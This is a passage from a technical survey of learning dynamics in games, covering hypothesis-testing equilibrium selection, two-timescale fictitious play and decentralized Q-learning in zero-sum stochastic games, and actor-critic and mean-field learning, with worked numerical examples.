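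The strategies may still cycle under the limiting belief, as they do in matching pennies, and the data then come from the whole cycle. If play visits the outcomes of the cycle in fixed long-run proportions, the probability of a false candidate falls at a rate equal to its average KL divergence over the cycle. The probability of every candidate that mispredicts payoffs at even one of those outcomes therefore goes to zero.

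Cycling can teach players different things than an equilibrium would. In the earlier example, two drivers keep switching together between two identical roads, so an app learns exactly how long the trip takes when two cars share a road, but nothing about the time for a single car. If the drivers took one road each, as in equilibrium, the app would learn the time for a single car but not for two.

It is much harder to ensure that the candidates include the truth when the unknown is the other players' strategies. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, recall that Bayesian players reach a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs give positive probability to everything that can actually happen. They add that this condition is hard to meet when players don't know one another's payoffs, because each player's behaviour depends on what the others learn.

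### Holding a hypothesis until a test rejects it

In 2003 Foster and Young proposed a procedure that does not need a true candidate at the start. Each player has a hypothesis about how often the opponent chooses each action, and plays a smoothed best response to it. After watching the opponent for s stages, the player keeps the hypothesis if the observed frequencies are not too improbable under it, and otherwise picks a new one at random from all possible frequency distributions. Foster and Young showed that, if players adjust the procedure's parameters gradually, their behaviour converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria in any finite game.

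The random choice breaks the cycles. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that if players do not take their opponents' payoffs into account, no smooth deterministic rule based on the frequencies of past play leads to equilibrium in every finite two-player game. In Shapley's game, a player who responds to the data always moves on to the next number in the cycle. Players who draw new hypotheses at random eventually draw a pair close to the equilibrium, and then they have no reason to change. The main difficulty in the proof is that players do not know when they have found an equilibrium and may leave it, so Foster and Young have to show that finding one takes much less time than leaving it.

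Occasional mistakes also help players out of traps such as the empty bridge. *Learning Within Rational-Expectations Equilibrium* (Norman, 2012) applies the procedure to an economy in which a government may believe in a false relationship between inflation and unemployment. The false model can fit all the data that the government's own policy generates. But individuals sometimes deviate by mistake, and with enough observations a test detects that the model is wrong. The probability that a test errs in either direction falls exponentially with the amount of data, so agents abandon false models relatively quickly and correct ones very rarely. Norman proves that, for any ε > 0, agents spend at least a share 1 − ε of the time near equilibrium if the tests are precise enough and use enough data.

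Foster and Young's 2006 procedure does not require players to observe their opponents. Each player occasionally tries a random action and compares the resulting payoffs with the usual ones. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player draws a new strategy at random. In any finite two-player game, both players are then near equilibrium with high probability at every late stage.

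### Which equilibrium the players find

If a game has several equilibria, the speed at which players abandon them determines where they spend their time. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, use this to select among equilibria. Players can hold only beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 1/M, and time is divided into episodes of T stages. Each episode works as follows:

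1. All players keep their beliefs about the others fixed and play smoothed best responses to them for T stages.
2. Each player i decides with probability γᵢ to test the belief. The test rejects it if the observed frequencies are further from it than a tolerance τ plus an allowance for sampling error.
3. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random, and every possible belief has a positive probability.
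4. A player whose belief passes may still draw a new one, with probability ξ^f(U). Here U is the payoff the player expects, f is an increasing function that the player chooses, and ξ is a small number.

A player who expects a high payoff therefore explores less. Yang and Wu show that as ξ tends to zero, players spend nearly all their time in states that satisfy two conditions. First, all beliefs are within τ of the strategies being played, which makes these strategies an approximate equilibrium. Second, the lowest value of f(U) among the players is as high as it can be in any state that meets the first condition.

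The proof starts with ξ equal to zero, so that tests never err and nobody explores. Players with consistent beliefs then never change them. A player whose belief is wrong can draw another wrong belief whose best response contradicts everyone else's beliefs. All players then reject their beliefs at the next test and may draw consistent ones together. Play can therefore move from any inconsistent state to any consistent one in two episodes with positive probability. When ξ is small but positive, players leave a consistent state mainly because the least satisfied player explores, and in the long run play is usually in the states that take longest to leave.

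Yang and Wu illustrate this with a stag hunt. Two hunters each earn 4 if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes for hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone earns nothing. Stag is a hunter's best response only if they believe the other will hunt stag with a probability above 3/4, so fictitious play settles on hare from most starting beliefs. With f(U) = U and ξ = 0.01, a hunter with a consistent belief explores about once in a million episodes when both hunt hare, and about once in a hundred million when both hunt stag. Ignoring constant factors, they therefore spend about a hundred times as long hunting stag as hunting hare.

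The guarantee applies to the very long run. For the stag hunt with ε = 0.1, Yang and Wu's sufficient conditions require a tolerance τ of about 0.0001 and a belief grid with at least 22 million steps. To detect a belief that exceeds the tolerance by another 0.0001 with an error probability of one in a thousand, a player needs about three billion stages per episode. The procedure might work with much coarser settings, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

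Players can also earn less at equilibrium than by cycling. In Shapley's game, hypothesis testers would spend most of their time near the only equilibrium, where they earn 1/3 each, while players who cycle in fictitious play average 1/2 each.

Players can influence the selection through their choice of f. In another of Yang and Wu's examples, a couple earns 2 and 1 if both go to the opera, 1 and 2 if both go to the football, and nothing if they go separately. If both use f(U) = U, the lower of the two values is 1 at either place, and they spend most of their time at one or the other. If player 2 uses f(U) = U − 0.1, the lower value at the opera falls to 0.9 and player 2 is slightly quicker to give up on it. The couple then spends almost all its time at the football, which player 2 prefers. Player 1 could reply with f(U) = U − 0.2, which brings them back to the opera. Yang and Wu do not analyse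 the game in which players choose f strategically.

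## Zero-sum stochastic games: slow estimates of future payoffs

In a *stochastic game*, which Shapley introduced in 1953, players' actions at one stage can change the true payoffs at the next, unlike in the games so far. The game has several *states*. The current state determines the payoffs, and the players' actions, together with chance, determine the next state. A payoff k stages later counts γ^k times as much, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. The best-understood case has two players and is *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss.

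### Two tables

Suppose two players sit at either a low table or a high table. In each stage, each player shows heads or tails, and player 2 pays player 1 if the coins match. The payment is 2 at the low table and 6 at the high table. If both show heads at the low table, they play the next stage at the high table and then return to the low table. The discount factor is 1/2.

A match on heads at the low table also takes the players to the high table, where player 1 can expect more. Let D be what this move is worth to player 1, which is half the difference between the values of the two tables. Player 1 then effectively receives 2 + D for a match on heads, 2 for a match on tails and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 2/(4 + D), which is 40% if D is 1. If the players ignored the future, they would act as if D were 0 and show heads half the time.

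The right strategy at the low table therefore depends on the value of the high table. Players who are learning have to estimate that value, and each time they revise their estimate, the game at the low table changes. Their new strategies then change the value of the low table, and so the value of the high table, because play always returns from the high table to the low one. Convergence results for fictitious play in zero-sum games assume fixed payoffs, so they don't cover a game whose payoffs change as the players learn.

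Shapley showed how to compute the solution. Every zero-sum game has a *value*, the average payoff that player 1 can guarantee and player 2 can keep player 1 from exceeding. Shapley's method starts with any guess for the value of each state. It uses the guesses to calculate what each pair of actions is worth in each state, including future payoffs, then replaces each guess with the value of the resulting game and repeats.

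| Round | Value of low table | Value of high table | Heads at low table | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 4.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 3.50 | 41% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 3.85 | 41% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 2.20 | 4.02 | 41% | 0.17 |
| Limit | 2.37 | 4.18 | 41% | 0 |

Changing each payoff in a zero-sum game by at most ε changes the game's value by at most ε. Since future payoffs are discounted by γ, Shapley's iteration is a contraction with factor γ, and the error at least halves in each round when γ ≤ 1/2. This argument doesn't extend to general-sum games, because they can have several equilibria with different payoffs.

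### Two-timescale fictitious play

Shapley's procedure requires someone to solve a game for every state in every round. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games*, replaced this with ordinary learning. Each player keeps a belief about how the opponent plays in each state, and an estimate Q(s, a) of what each pair of actions a is worth in state s, including the future. At each stage, a player does the following:

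1. Observe the current state s and choose the action with the highest expected payoff, according to Q(s, ·) and the belief about the opponent.
2. Observe the opponent's action and update the belief for state s:
   new belief = old belief + a(c) · (observed action − old belief).
3. Update the estimate for every pair of actions in state s:
   new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + b(c) · [r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) − old Q(s, a)].

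Here c counts the visits to state s, r(s, a) is the player's payoff at this stage, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The player's estimate of the value of s′ is v(s′), the highest expected payoff in that state according to the player's current Q and belief. The belief update represents an observed action as a distribution with probability 1 on that action.

The step sizes a(c) and b(c) must tend to zero and have infinite sums, and b(c)/a(c) must tend to zero. Borkar's condition that the squared step sizes have finite sums isn't needed here because the players know the payoffs and transition probabilities, so the updates contain no random errors. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar also assume that play visits every state infinitely often. They prove that, with probability 1, the beliefs converge to an equilibrium in which each player's strategy depends only on the current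 state, and the estimates Q converge to the actions' values in that equilibrium.

As in ordinary fictitious play, only the records of play converge. At the low table, the records approach 41% heads, while the players keep switching between heads and tails.

The players don't have to know that the game is zero-sum. Each uses only their own payoffs and learns a best response if the opponent's strategy converges. With a single state and no weight on the future, the procedure is classical fictitious play.

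### Why the estimates converge

As in Borkar's proof, the slow variable, here Q, becomes constant on the fast timescale in the limit. One state affects another only through changes in Q, so in the limit we can study each state separately, with Q fixed. In each state s, the beliefs then follow continuous-time best-response dynamics in a game with payoffs Q₁(s, ·) and Q₂(s, ·).

For fixed zero-sum payoffs, Christopher Harris had shown in 1998 why these dynamics converge. Let h₁ and h₂ be the payoffs that the two players expect from their best responses. Their sum is never negative, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. Along the dynamics,

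d(h₁ + h₂)/dt = −(h₁ + h₂) + [Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a)],

where a is the pair of current best responses. When the payoffs sum to zero, the bracket vanishes and h₁ + h₂ shrinks exponentially.

The true payoffs sum to zero, but the players' estimates may not. For example, both players can be too optimistic at once. Let M be the largest absolute value of Q₁ + Q₂ over all pairs of actions in the state. The bracket can then be as large as M, so h₁ + h₂ no longer has to fall to zero. Fictitious play might then cycle, as it does in Shapley's game.

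Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar solve it with a Lyapunov function that allows for the mismatch:

V = max(h₁ + h₂ − λM, 0), with λ between 1 and 1/γ.

V falls whenever it is positive, because h₁ + h₂ then exceeds the bracket. The sum of the players' value estimates in each state is therefore at most λM plus an error that vanishes over time.

On the slow clock, the payoffs r cancel when we add the two players' update rules, and the sum Q₁ + Q₂ moves towards γ times the average sum of the value estimates in the next state. This target is at most γλ times the largest mismatch in any state. Since γλ is less than 1, the mismatch shrinks to zero. For example, with γ = 1/2 and λ = 1.2, the target is at most 60% of the largest current mismatch.

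The update uses a player's best-response payoff v, whereas Shapley's iteration uses the value of the game. A best response to a particular belief earns at least the value, so v is at least the value. It exceeds the value by at most the sum of both players' value estimates plus M, and both the sum and M tend to zero. The slow updates are therefore Shapley's iteration with small steps and a vanishing error. The contraction argument still works even though the players update only the state they are in.

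Borkar's theorem requires the fast variable to have a single resting point for each value of the slow one. A zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but they all have the same value, so the slow estimates move in the same direction whichever equilibrium the strategies reach.

The proof extends to games that are nearly zero-sum. If the sum of the players' payoffs is at most d in absolute value, the long-run error in Q is at most d(1 + γ)/(γ(1 − γ)²). For d = 0.01, this bound is 0.12 when γ is 0.5 and 0.56 when γ is 0.8.

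The contraction requires discounting. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar cite a 2007 example by Schoenmakers, Flesch and Thuijsman in which players care about their long-run average payoff instead. The example has only two states and two actions per player, yet a version of fictitious play can fail to converge to an equilibrium.

### One table

The following calculation, made for this example, shows how quickly the mismatch disappears. Suppose the low table is the only one. Player 1 earns 1 per stage on average in equilibrium, so with γ = 1/2 the game is worth 2 to player 1 and −2 to player 2. Let the steps be a(n) = n^(−0.6) and b(n) = 1/n. At stage 1,000, each player correctly believes that the other shows heads half the time but overestimates future payoffs by 2, so player 1 expects 4 and player 2 expects 0.

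With one table, the players' current actions don't change the value of the future, so the estimates don't affect their actions, but their beliefs do affect the estimates. If player 1 believes that player 2 shows heads with probability q, and player 2 believes that player 1 does so with probability p, they expect 1 + |2q − 1| and −1 + |2p − 1| from the current stage. The sum of the two excesses, g = |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|, shrinks at rate 1 on the fast clock. But each time a belief crosses one half, it overshoots, which adds about a(n) to g on average. There are about 1/g crossings per unit of fast time, so the two effects balance when g² = a(n), or g = n^(−0.3).

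On the slow clock, the sum S of the two estimates follows dS/dt = −(1 − γ)S + g.

| Stage | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.69 | −1.31 | 1.38 |
| 100,000 | 2.25 | −1.75 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.09 | −1.91 | 0.19 |

The initial optimism shrinks like n^(−(1−γ)), here n^(−1/2). The rest of the sum comes from g, which accounts for almost half of what remains of the sum after a million stages. A best response to a slightly wrong belief always appears to earn more than the value of the game, so these errors have the same sign for both players and don't cancel. This is the loss that Sarkar and Aggarwal found when the slow variable's drift has a kink.

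The discount factor matters greatly. With γ = 0.8 and the same initial optimism, the sum would still be about 1.2 after a million stages. Larger slow steps reduce the error faster. With b(n) = n^(−0.9), which is still much smaller than a(n), 2% of the initial error would remain after a million stages, compared with 25% for b(n) = 1/n.

### A shared estimate, or different speeds

Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020) avoid the mismatch by giving both players the same estimate of future payoffs. In their continuous-time model, each player moves a mixed strategy towards a best response to the opponent's current strategy, while the shared estimate for each state slowly follows the average payoff over time. The game in each state is then always zero-sum, and Harris's argument applies without a new Lyapunov function. In the basic model, the players continuously adjust their strategies in every state, including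 those they aren't in. Leslie and colleagues also study a version in which the game moves between states at random times.

A shared estimate is harder to justify as a description of independent players, because they would have to agree on it. Vrieze and Tijs used one in 1982, based on only one player's payoffs. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar point out that the players' estimates would also sum to zero if each player recorded their own play as well as their opponent's and estimated the average payoff from both records. They consider this unnatural, since players know their own strategies.

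Independent players may also learn at different speeds. Sayin and Cetiner (2022), in *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, proved that two-timescale fictitious play still converges if the discount factor is less than the product of the ratios of the players' step sizes. For example, if one player's steps are 90% as large as the other's for both beliefs and estimates, the product is 0.81, so the result covers a discount factor of 0.8 but not 0.9. If the players' steps are equal, the product is 1 and the result covers every discount factor. The condition is sufficient, so play may still converge when the condition is not met.

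### Players who know less

In a second version of their model, Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar assume that players don't know the payoffs or transition probabilities in advance and learn them from experience, while still observing each other's actions. A player then updates only the estimate for the pair of actions just played, using the payoff received and the estimated value of the next state. Each player also chooses a random action with a small probability ε, so that every action gets tried.

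The separation of speeds is now harder to maintain, because the step size for a pair of actions depends on how often the players have chosen that pair, and they may rarely choose it. Suppose the beliefs move in steps of a(c) = c^(−0.6) after c visits to a state, and the estimate for a pair moves in steps of b(c) = 1/c after the players have chosen it c times. If a pair comes up in 1% of the visits, its estimate moves in larger steps than the beliefs do until the players have visited the state about 100,000 times. The theorem therefore requires b(mc)/a(c), with mc rounded down, to tend to zero for every fixed fraction m. It also requires the squares of the steps to have finite sums, because the observed transitions are random.

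The estimates then end near the true values, with an error proportional to ε, but the constant is large. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.8, the bound on the error in Q is 450ε. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar simulated a game with three states, four actions per player, γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02. For payoffs in that range, the bound would be 9, which is almost uninformative because the estimates lie between −5 and 5. In the simulation, the estimates approached the equilibrium values, though more slowly and with more noise than when the players knew the game.

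Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, went further. Their players see only the current state and their own payoffs, and may not even know that they have an opponent. ("Markov game" is another name for a stochastic game.) Without seeing the opponent's actions, a player can't keep a record of them. Instead, each player estimates q(s, a), the worth of their own action a in state s, which reflects how the opponent plays:

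new q(s, a) = old q(s, a) + [a(c)/π(a)] · [payoff + γ · v(next state) − old q(s, a)]

new v(s) = old v(s) + b(c) · [average of q(s, ·) under π − old v(s)].

The player chooses action a with probability π(a) proportional to exp(q(s, a)/τ). The *temperature* τ sets how often the player tries actions that seem worse. The player updates q(s, a) only for the action just taken, so dividing the step size by π(a) compensates for rare actions. An action with a 10% chance is updated on about one visit in ten, with a step ten times as large. Steps are capped at 1.

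Changes in q can come from changes in the opponent's play or in the value of future states. Because v changes slowly, a player can attribute most short-run changes in q to the opponent.

If the temperature falls to a positive limit τ, the final error in the value estimates is at most τ · log(|A₁||A₂|) · g(γ), where the players have |A₁| and |A₂| actions and g(γ) is about 55 for γ = 0.8. With three actions each, the bound is about 121τ. If the temperature falls to zero slowly enough, the estimates converge exactly, but this requires that every sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. For a positive limit, it is enough that some sequence can.

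Exact convergence may take extremely long. The proof relies on the cap on the steps eventually having no effect, which is guaranteed once a(c) · exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)) is below one over the number of actions, where R is the largest payoff. With R = 1, γ = 0.8, three actions and a(c) = c^(−0.6), this condition holds after a million visits only if the temperature τ is above 1.4. At that temperature, the error bound is about 170, although the game's values lie between −5 and 5. Learning may work much earlier than the proof can guarantee.

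### Three speeds

Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, add a third speed. Their players also see only the state and their own payoffs. But where the players of Sayin, Zhang and colleagues respond directly to q, these keep an explicit strategy that changes gradually. Three quantities follow one another:

| Quantity | Moves towards | Step size at stage k |
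|---|---|---|
| Worth of own actions, q | payoff plus discounted value of the next state | (k + 1)^(−ρ₁) |
| Strategy, π | best response to q, with exploration ε | (k + 1)^(−ρ₂) |
| Value of each state, v | average of q under π | 1/(k + 1) |

The exponents satisfy ½ < ρ₁ < ρ₂ < 1. Since q is fastest, it always reflects the opponent's current strategy and the current value estimates. The strategies behave like fictitious play in a nearly fixed game, and the values follow Shapley's iteration. Donmez and colleagues assume that every state can follow every other, whatever the players do. They prove that the most a player could gain by deviating eventually falls to at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² times the largest average payoff. They only outline the proof for the zero-sum case because it closely follows the earlier ones.

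The experiments used random games with three states, three actions per player, γ = 0.8 and payoffs of at most 1. With ε = 0.002, the guaranteed bound on the possible gain is 0.1, compared with a largest possible total payoff of 5. The possible gain, averaged over ten runs, fell below 0.1 within ten million stages. Decentralized Q-learning performed similarly.

The simulation used slow steps of 10/(k + 1) instead of the theorem's 1/(k + 1). The pull on the values has strength 1 − γ = 0.2, so with the theorem's steps about 4% of an initial error in the values would remain after ten million stages, whereas with steps ten times as large it practically disappears. The early stages are also noisy. A player may choose an action with probability as low as ε/3, so with the simulation's ρ₁ = 0.6, the adjusted step for q is certain to be below 1 only after about 200,000 stages.

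Donmez and colleagues prove the same guarantee for games in which all players have identical payoffs. They can't use Shapley's contraction there, so they show that the value estimates eventually almost never fall. Since the estimates are bounded, they converge. In one step of the proof, they claim that the difference between the players' estimates shrinks like 1/k. However, their recursion for this difference has a pull of only 1 − γ, as in the one-table example, so the difference can shrink as slowly as k^(−(1−γ)). The proof then seems to need the extra condition ρ₂ > γ, which their simulation satisfies with ρ₂ = 0.95.

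### Finite-sample bounds

These theorems all describe the limit and give no rate of convergence. The review *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) lists bounds for a finite number of stages as an open problem for its dynamics. *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) also leaves the rate of decentralized Q-learning open. It cites a rate of k^(−1/3) for a different method, in which both players follow the slope of their payoffs. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as many stages. The general results for two step sizes don't apply directly to this method, because a player's total payoff in a stochastic game is not concave in that player's strategy.

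Bounds are easier to prove if the players keep their value estimates fixed while they adjust their strategies. According to Donmez and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2023) obtained finite-sample guarantees for zero-sum stochastic games this way, using an inner loop in which the players adjust their strategies and update the values only at the end. A method by Wei and colleagues (2021) also has a convergence rate, but when players have to learn from samples, they must agree to play several stages between updates.

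*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) considers algorithms in which each player uses only the current state and their own payoffs. It takes a first step towards removing the assumptions that earlier results needed about how the game moves between states. The game with two tables, for instance, violates the assumption that every state can be reached from every other whatever the players do, because player 2 could prevent any visit to the high table by always showing tails at the low table.

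## Actor–critic learning and mean-field games: choosing which variable is slow

Borkar's theorem allows either strategies or beliefs to be the slow variable. Players who must learn the payoffs of their actions usually need fast estimates and slow strategies. Some researchers argue that in games with very large populations, the choice of slow variable determines whether players reach a competitive equilibrium or the outcome a planner would choose.

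### Fast payoff estimates and slow strategies

In *actor–critic* learning, the critic estimates the value of each action, and the actor, which is the strategy, gradually shifts towards actions with high estimates. In 1997 Borkar and Vijay Konda analysed such learning for a single decision maker, with a fast critic and a slow actor. Leslie and Collins (2002), in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games*, extended the idea to repeated games in which players observe only their own payoffs and may not know that they are playing a game.

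After playing action j at stage n and receiving the payoff R, each player makes two updates:

new Q(j) = old Q(j) + a(n) · [R − old Q(j)]

new π = old π + b(n) · [β(Q) − old π]

Q(j) is the estimated payoff of action j, and π is the player's strategy. The smoothed best response β(Q) can be, for example, the exponential rule with temperature τ from decentralized Q-learning. The strategies are slow because b(n)/a(n) tends to zero.

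On the fast timescale, the other players' strategies are constant, so the payoffs from each action come from a fixed distribution. Q(j) moves on average at rate π(j) · [r(j) − Q(j)], where r(j) is the true expected payoff of j against those strategies. It converges to r(j) as long as the player keeps trying j, which smoothing ensures. If strategies changed as fast as the estimates, each estimate would mix in payoffs earned against strategies that opponents had since changed.

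On the slow clock, the estimates are therefore correct, and the strategies follow

dπᵢ/dt = βᵢ(π₋ᵢ) − πᵢ,

where π₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except player i. Smooth fictitious play, in which players know their payoffs and observe each other's actions, leads to the same equation. Players who see only their own payoffs thus behave in the long run like much better informed ones. The resting points are *Nash distributions*, where every player's strategy is a smoothed best response to the others. They differ slightly from Nash equilibria, as in the town with smooth responses.

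Leslie and Collins prove that play converges to a Nash distribution in two-player zero-sum games and in partnership games, where all players receive the same payoff, with any number of players. In a partnership game, the common payoff plus τ times a bonus for randomising rises along every path of the slow equation, because each player moves towards a strategy that increases this sum.

As in stochastic games, rarely chosen actions delay the separation of speeds. If one of two actions has a payoff 1 lower than the other and τ is 0.1, the player chooses the worse action about once in 22,000 stages. With a(n) = n^(−0.6) and b(n) = n^(−0.9), the strategies update more slowly than the estimate for that action only after about 3 · 10^14 stages.

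### Giving each player a different speed

In Shapley's game, the slow equation has a single resting point, the equal mixture, but at low temperatures play circles around it. With the exponential rule above, linearizing the slow equation gives a threshold of τ = 1/6. Leslie and Collins could not prove that play never settles at the unstable point. The usual proof relies on noise that keeps pushing play away, but here the noise acts on the payoff estimates and fades from the slow equation. They proved only that play has a positive probability of ending up elsewhere.

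Their remedy is to let the players change their strategies at different speeds, all of them slower than the payoff estimates. They extend Borkar's theorem to any number of timescales. With two players, the faster one is always at a smoothed best response to the slower one, which leaves an equation for player 1 alone:

dπ₁/dt = β₁(β₂(π₁)) − π₁.

In Shapley's game, player 2's best response to 1 is 3. If player 1, who wants to match, leans towards 1, a fast opponent moves to 3 immediately, which pushes player 1 away from 1. The same happens with the other two numbers. Leslie and Collins show that the equation for player 1's strategy shrinks every area in the plane of player 1's strategies at a rate of at least 2, which rules out closed loops. Play therefore converges to the equilibrium with probability 1 at any temperature.

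According to the linear calculation, the players' speeds must differ by a factor of about 12 when τ = 0.1, and either player can be the faster one. If the ratio of the step sizes tends to zero, the speeds eventually differ by more than any such factor.

The same remedy works in James Jordan's three-player version of matching pennies. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. With equal speeds and the exponential rule, the equilibrium is unstable for τ below 1/4. With three different speeds, play converges regardless of which player has which speed.

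Players can arrange to learn at different speeds without communicating. If each player draws the exponent of the step size at random from a continuous range, the exponents differ with probability 1. However, in partnership games with three or more players, convergence is guaranteed when the speeds are equal. When they differ, the faster players may have several equilibria for a given strategy of the slowest, so the extended theorem no longer applies.

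### Fast payoff estimates and slow beliefs about others

A player who can observe the others may want to estimate the payoff of every combination of actions, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of players. *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games* (Kara and Başar, 2025) studies games in which a player's payoff depends on the others only through how many of them choose each action. With five players and three actions, this reduces a player's payoff table from 243 entries to 45.

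Each player updates a payoff table quickly and a belief slowly. The table estimates the player's payoff for each of their own actions and each possible count of the others' actions. The belief is a running distribution over those counts, like the records in fictitious play. At most stages, every player plays a best response to their belief according to the table. With a small probability δ, all players choose at random at the same stage, so that every entry in the table gets new data. Kara and Başar expect that the players could also experiment independently.

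Their convergence result assumes *polymatrix* games, in which a player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games against each opponent. The counts then contain all the information needed to compute expected payoffs. If best-response dynamics with the same random choices lead to the set of approximate equilibria, the action frequencies converge to that set. This holds for zero-sum or potential polymatrix games when δ is small enough.

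In a simulation, four players each played rock–paper–scissors against the other three, with random disturbances of up to 4 points added to payoffs between −3 and 3. The frequency of each action approached 1/3, faster than in fictitious play with a full table of 81 entries or in a method without beliefs about others.

The simulation used step sizes of k^(−0.6) for the payoffs and k^(−0.7) for the beliefs. Even at k = 1,000,000, the smaller step is still about a quarter of the larger. This weak separation does little harm here because the payoff of a given combination of actions is fixed, whatever the players believe, so the payoff estimates converge to the true values at any relative speed. In the method of Leslie and Collins, by contrast, the target of each estimate moves whenever an opponent's strategy changes.

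### One algorithm for a competitive and a cooperative problem

In a *mean-field game*, each player belongs to a very large population and has no noticeable effect on its distribution μ over states. A player in state x chooses an action a, incurs a cost f(x, a, μ), and moves to a new state at random. Costs are discounted by a factor γ. At the competitive equilibrium, each player minimises their own costs given μ, and μ is the distribution that this behaviour produces. In the corresponding *mean-field control* problem, a planner chooses one rule for everyone, taking into account its effect on μ.

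Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2020), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, propose one pair of updates for both problems:

new μ = old μ + ρ_μ · [distribution one stage later − old μ]

new Q(x, a) = old Q(x, a) + ρ_Q · [f(x, a, μ) + γ · Σ p(x′ | x, a, μ) · min Q(x′, ·) − old Q(x, a)]

Q and p mean the same as in stochastic games, except that Q now estimates a cost. "One stage later" assumes that everyone takes the action with the lowest Q in their state.

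If ρ_μ/ρ_Q tends to zero, the population distribution μ changes much more slowly than Q. Q settles at the optimal costs against the current μ, and μ then drifts towards the distribution that optimal behaviour generates. If μ converges, no player can do better by deviating, so the limit is a competitive equilibrium.

If ρ_Q/ρ_μ tends to zero, the population adapts at once to any change in the rule implied by Q. Angiuli and colleagues therefore calculate the cost in Q(x, a) using the distribution that would result if everyone took action a in state x and followed the rule in every other state. Q then includes the effect of everyone acting as the player does, as the planner's costs do, and the algorithm settles at the cooperative optimum.

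### A congestion example

The following example, constructed here, has no states and gives a different number in each case. Commuters choose how much to drive, a, and each would like a to be 1. Driving less or more costs (a − 1)². Delays are proportional to the average m of everyone's driving, so a commuter who drives a loses a · m:

cost = (a − 1)² + a · m.

Suppose the estimate of m is slow. Commuters treat it as fixed and choose a = 1 − m/2. The estimate then follows dm/dt = 1 − m/2 − m, which converges to m = 2/3. If m instead adjusts to each action the commuter evaluates, the cost is (a − 1)² + a², which is smallest at a = 1/2. The cost per commuter is higher in the first, competitive case (0.56) than in the second, cooperative case (0.50) because competitive commuters ignore the delays they cause others.

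The second calculation needs m to follow the particular action whose cost the commuter is recording. Suppose that it does so only in part: when the commuter tries a, the estimate moves a fraction θ of the way from its usual value m to a before the commuter records the cost. The recorded cost is (a − 1)² + a · [(1 − θ)m + θa], and commuters settle at

a = 2 / (3 + θ).

This is 0.67 for θ = 0, 0.57 for θ = 1/2 and 0.5 for θ = 1. With a population step of n^(−0.6) and a cost step of 1/n, the population estimate is the fast variable, but θ = n^(−0.6) still tends to zero, so the commuters end at the competitive value of 2/3.

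The rest points of the updates for μ and Q also do not depend on the step sizes. At rest, Q gives the optimal costs against μ, and μ is the distribution that the lowest-cost actions produce. Those are the conditions for a competitive equilibrium. Angiuli and colleagues obtain the planner's solution because they use the modified distribution, which depends on x and a, in the slow equation for Q. The updates as written contain only one μ for all states and actions, so their argument is incomplete for the cooperative case, though it is sound for the competitive one.

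### The numerical experiments

Angiuli and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a known solution. A player controls the speed a of a position x, which also jitters at random, and pays

½a² + ¼(x − 1.5m)² + ½(x − 0.6)² + 5m²

per unit of time, where m is the population's mean position. At the competitive equilibrium the mean is 0.8. The term 5m² has no influence on it, since no single player can change m. The planner does care about this term and, by a calculation from their equations, moves the mean to about 0.05.

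An, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Why does the two-timescale Q-learning converge to different mean field solutions?*, repeated the experiment with fixed step sizes, more episodes and a wider range of speeds.

| | Competitive run | Cooperative run |
|---|---|---|
| Angiuli and colleagues: exponents of the steps for Q and μ | 0.55 and 0.85 | 0.65 and 0.15 |
| Step for μ after 80,000 episodes | 0.00007 | 0.18 |
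| An and colleagues: fixed steps for Q and μ | 0.02 and 0.0001 | 0.0001 and 0.5 |
| Mean position in theory | 0.8 | 0.05 |

In both papers, the learned costs and speeds came close to the competitive solution with the first set of step sizes and to the cooperative solution with the second. In the experiments of Angiuli and colleagues, the error in the mean shrank steadily in the competitive run but oscillated in the cooperative run, where they averaged over the last 10,000 episodes to reduce the noise.

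The experiments reach the cooperative solution even though the averaged updates do not lead there, perhaps because the player cannot observe the population and the program estimates μ from the states that this one player visits. With a step of 0.18 or 0.5, the player's latest state makes up a large part of the estimate, so the player bears part of the cost that the population would bear if everyone were in that state. This resembles a large θ in the commuters' example. Angiuli and colleagues noticed that an exponent of 0.15 violates the condition that squared steps have a finite sum, and took the good results as a sign that one might relax it. The commuters' example suggests that the violation allows cooperation, since steps that satisfy the condition shrink to zero and remove the player's influence on the estimate. Nobody has proved this for the benchmark.

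### Ratios in between

An and colleagues also ran the benchmark with ρ_Q/ρ_μ equal to 10, 1 and 0.1. The learned costs seemed to converge to values between those of the competitive and cooperative solutions. They did not identify these limits but suggested that a mixture of the two problems might describe them. For the commuters, θ gives such a mixture, but θ depends on the size of the population step, not on its ratio to the other step.

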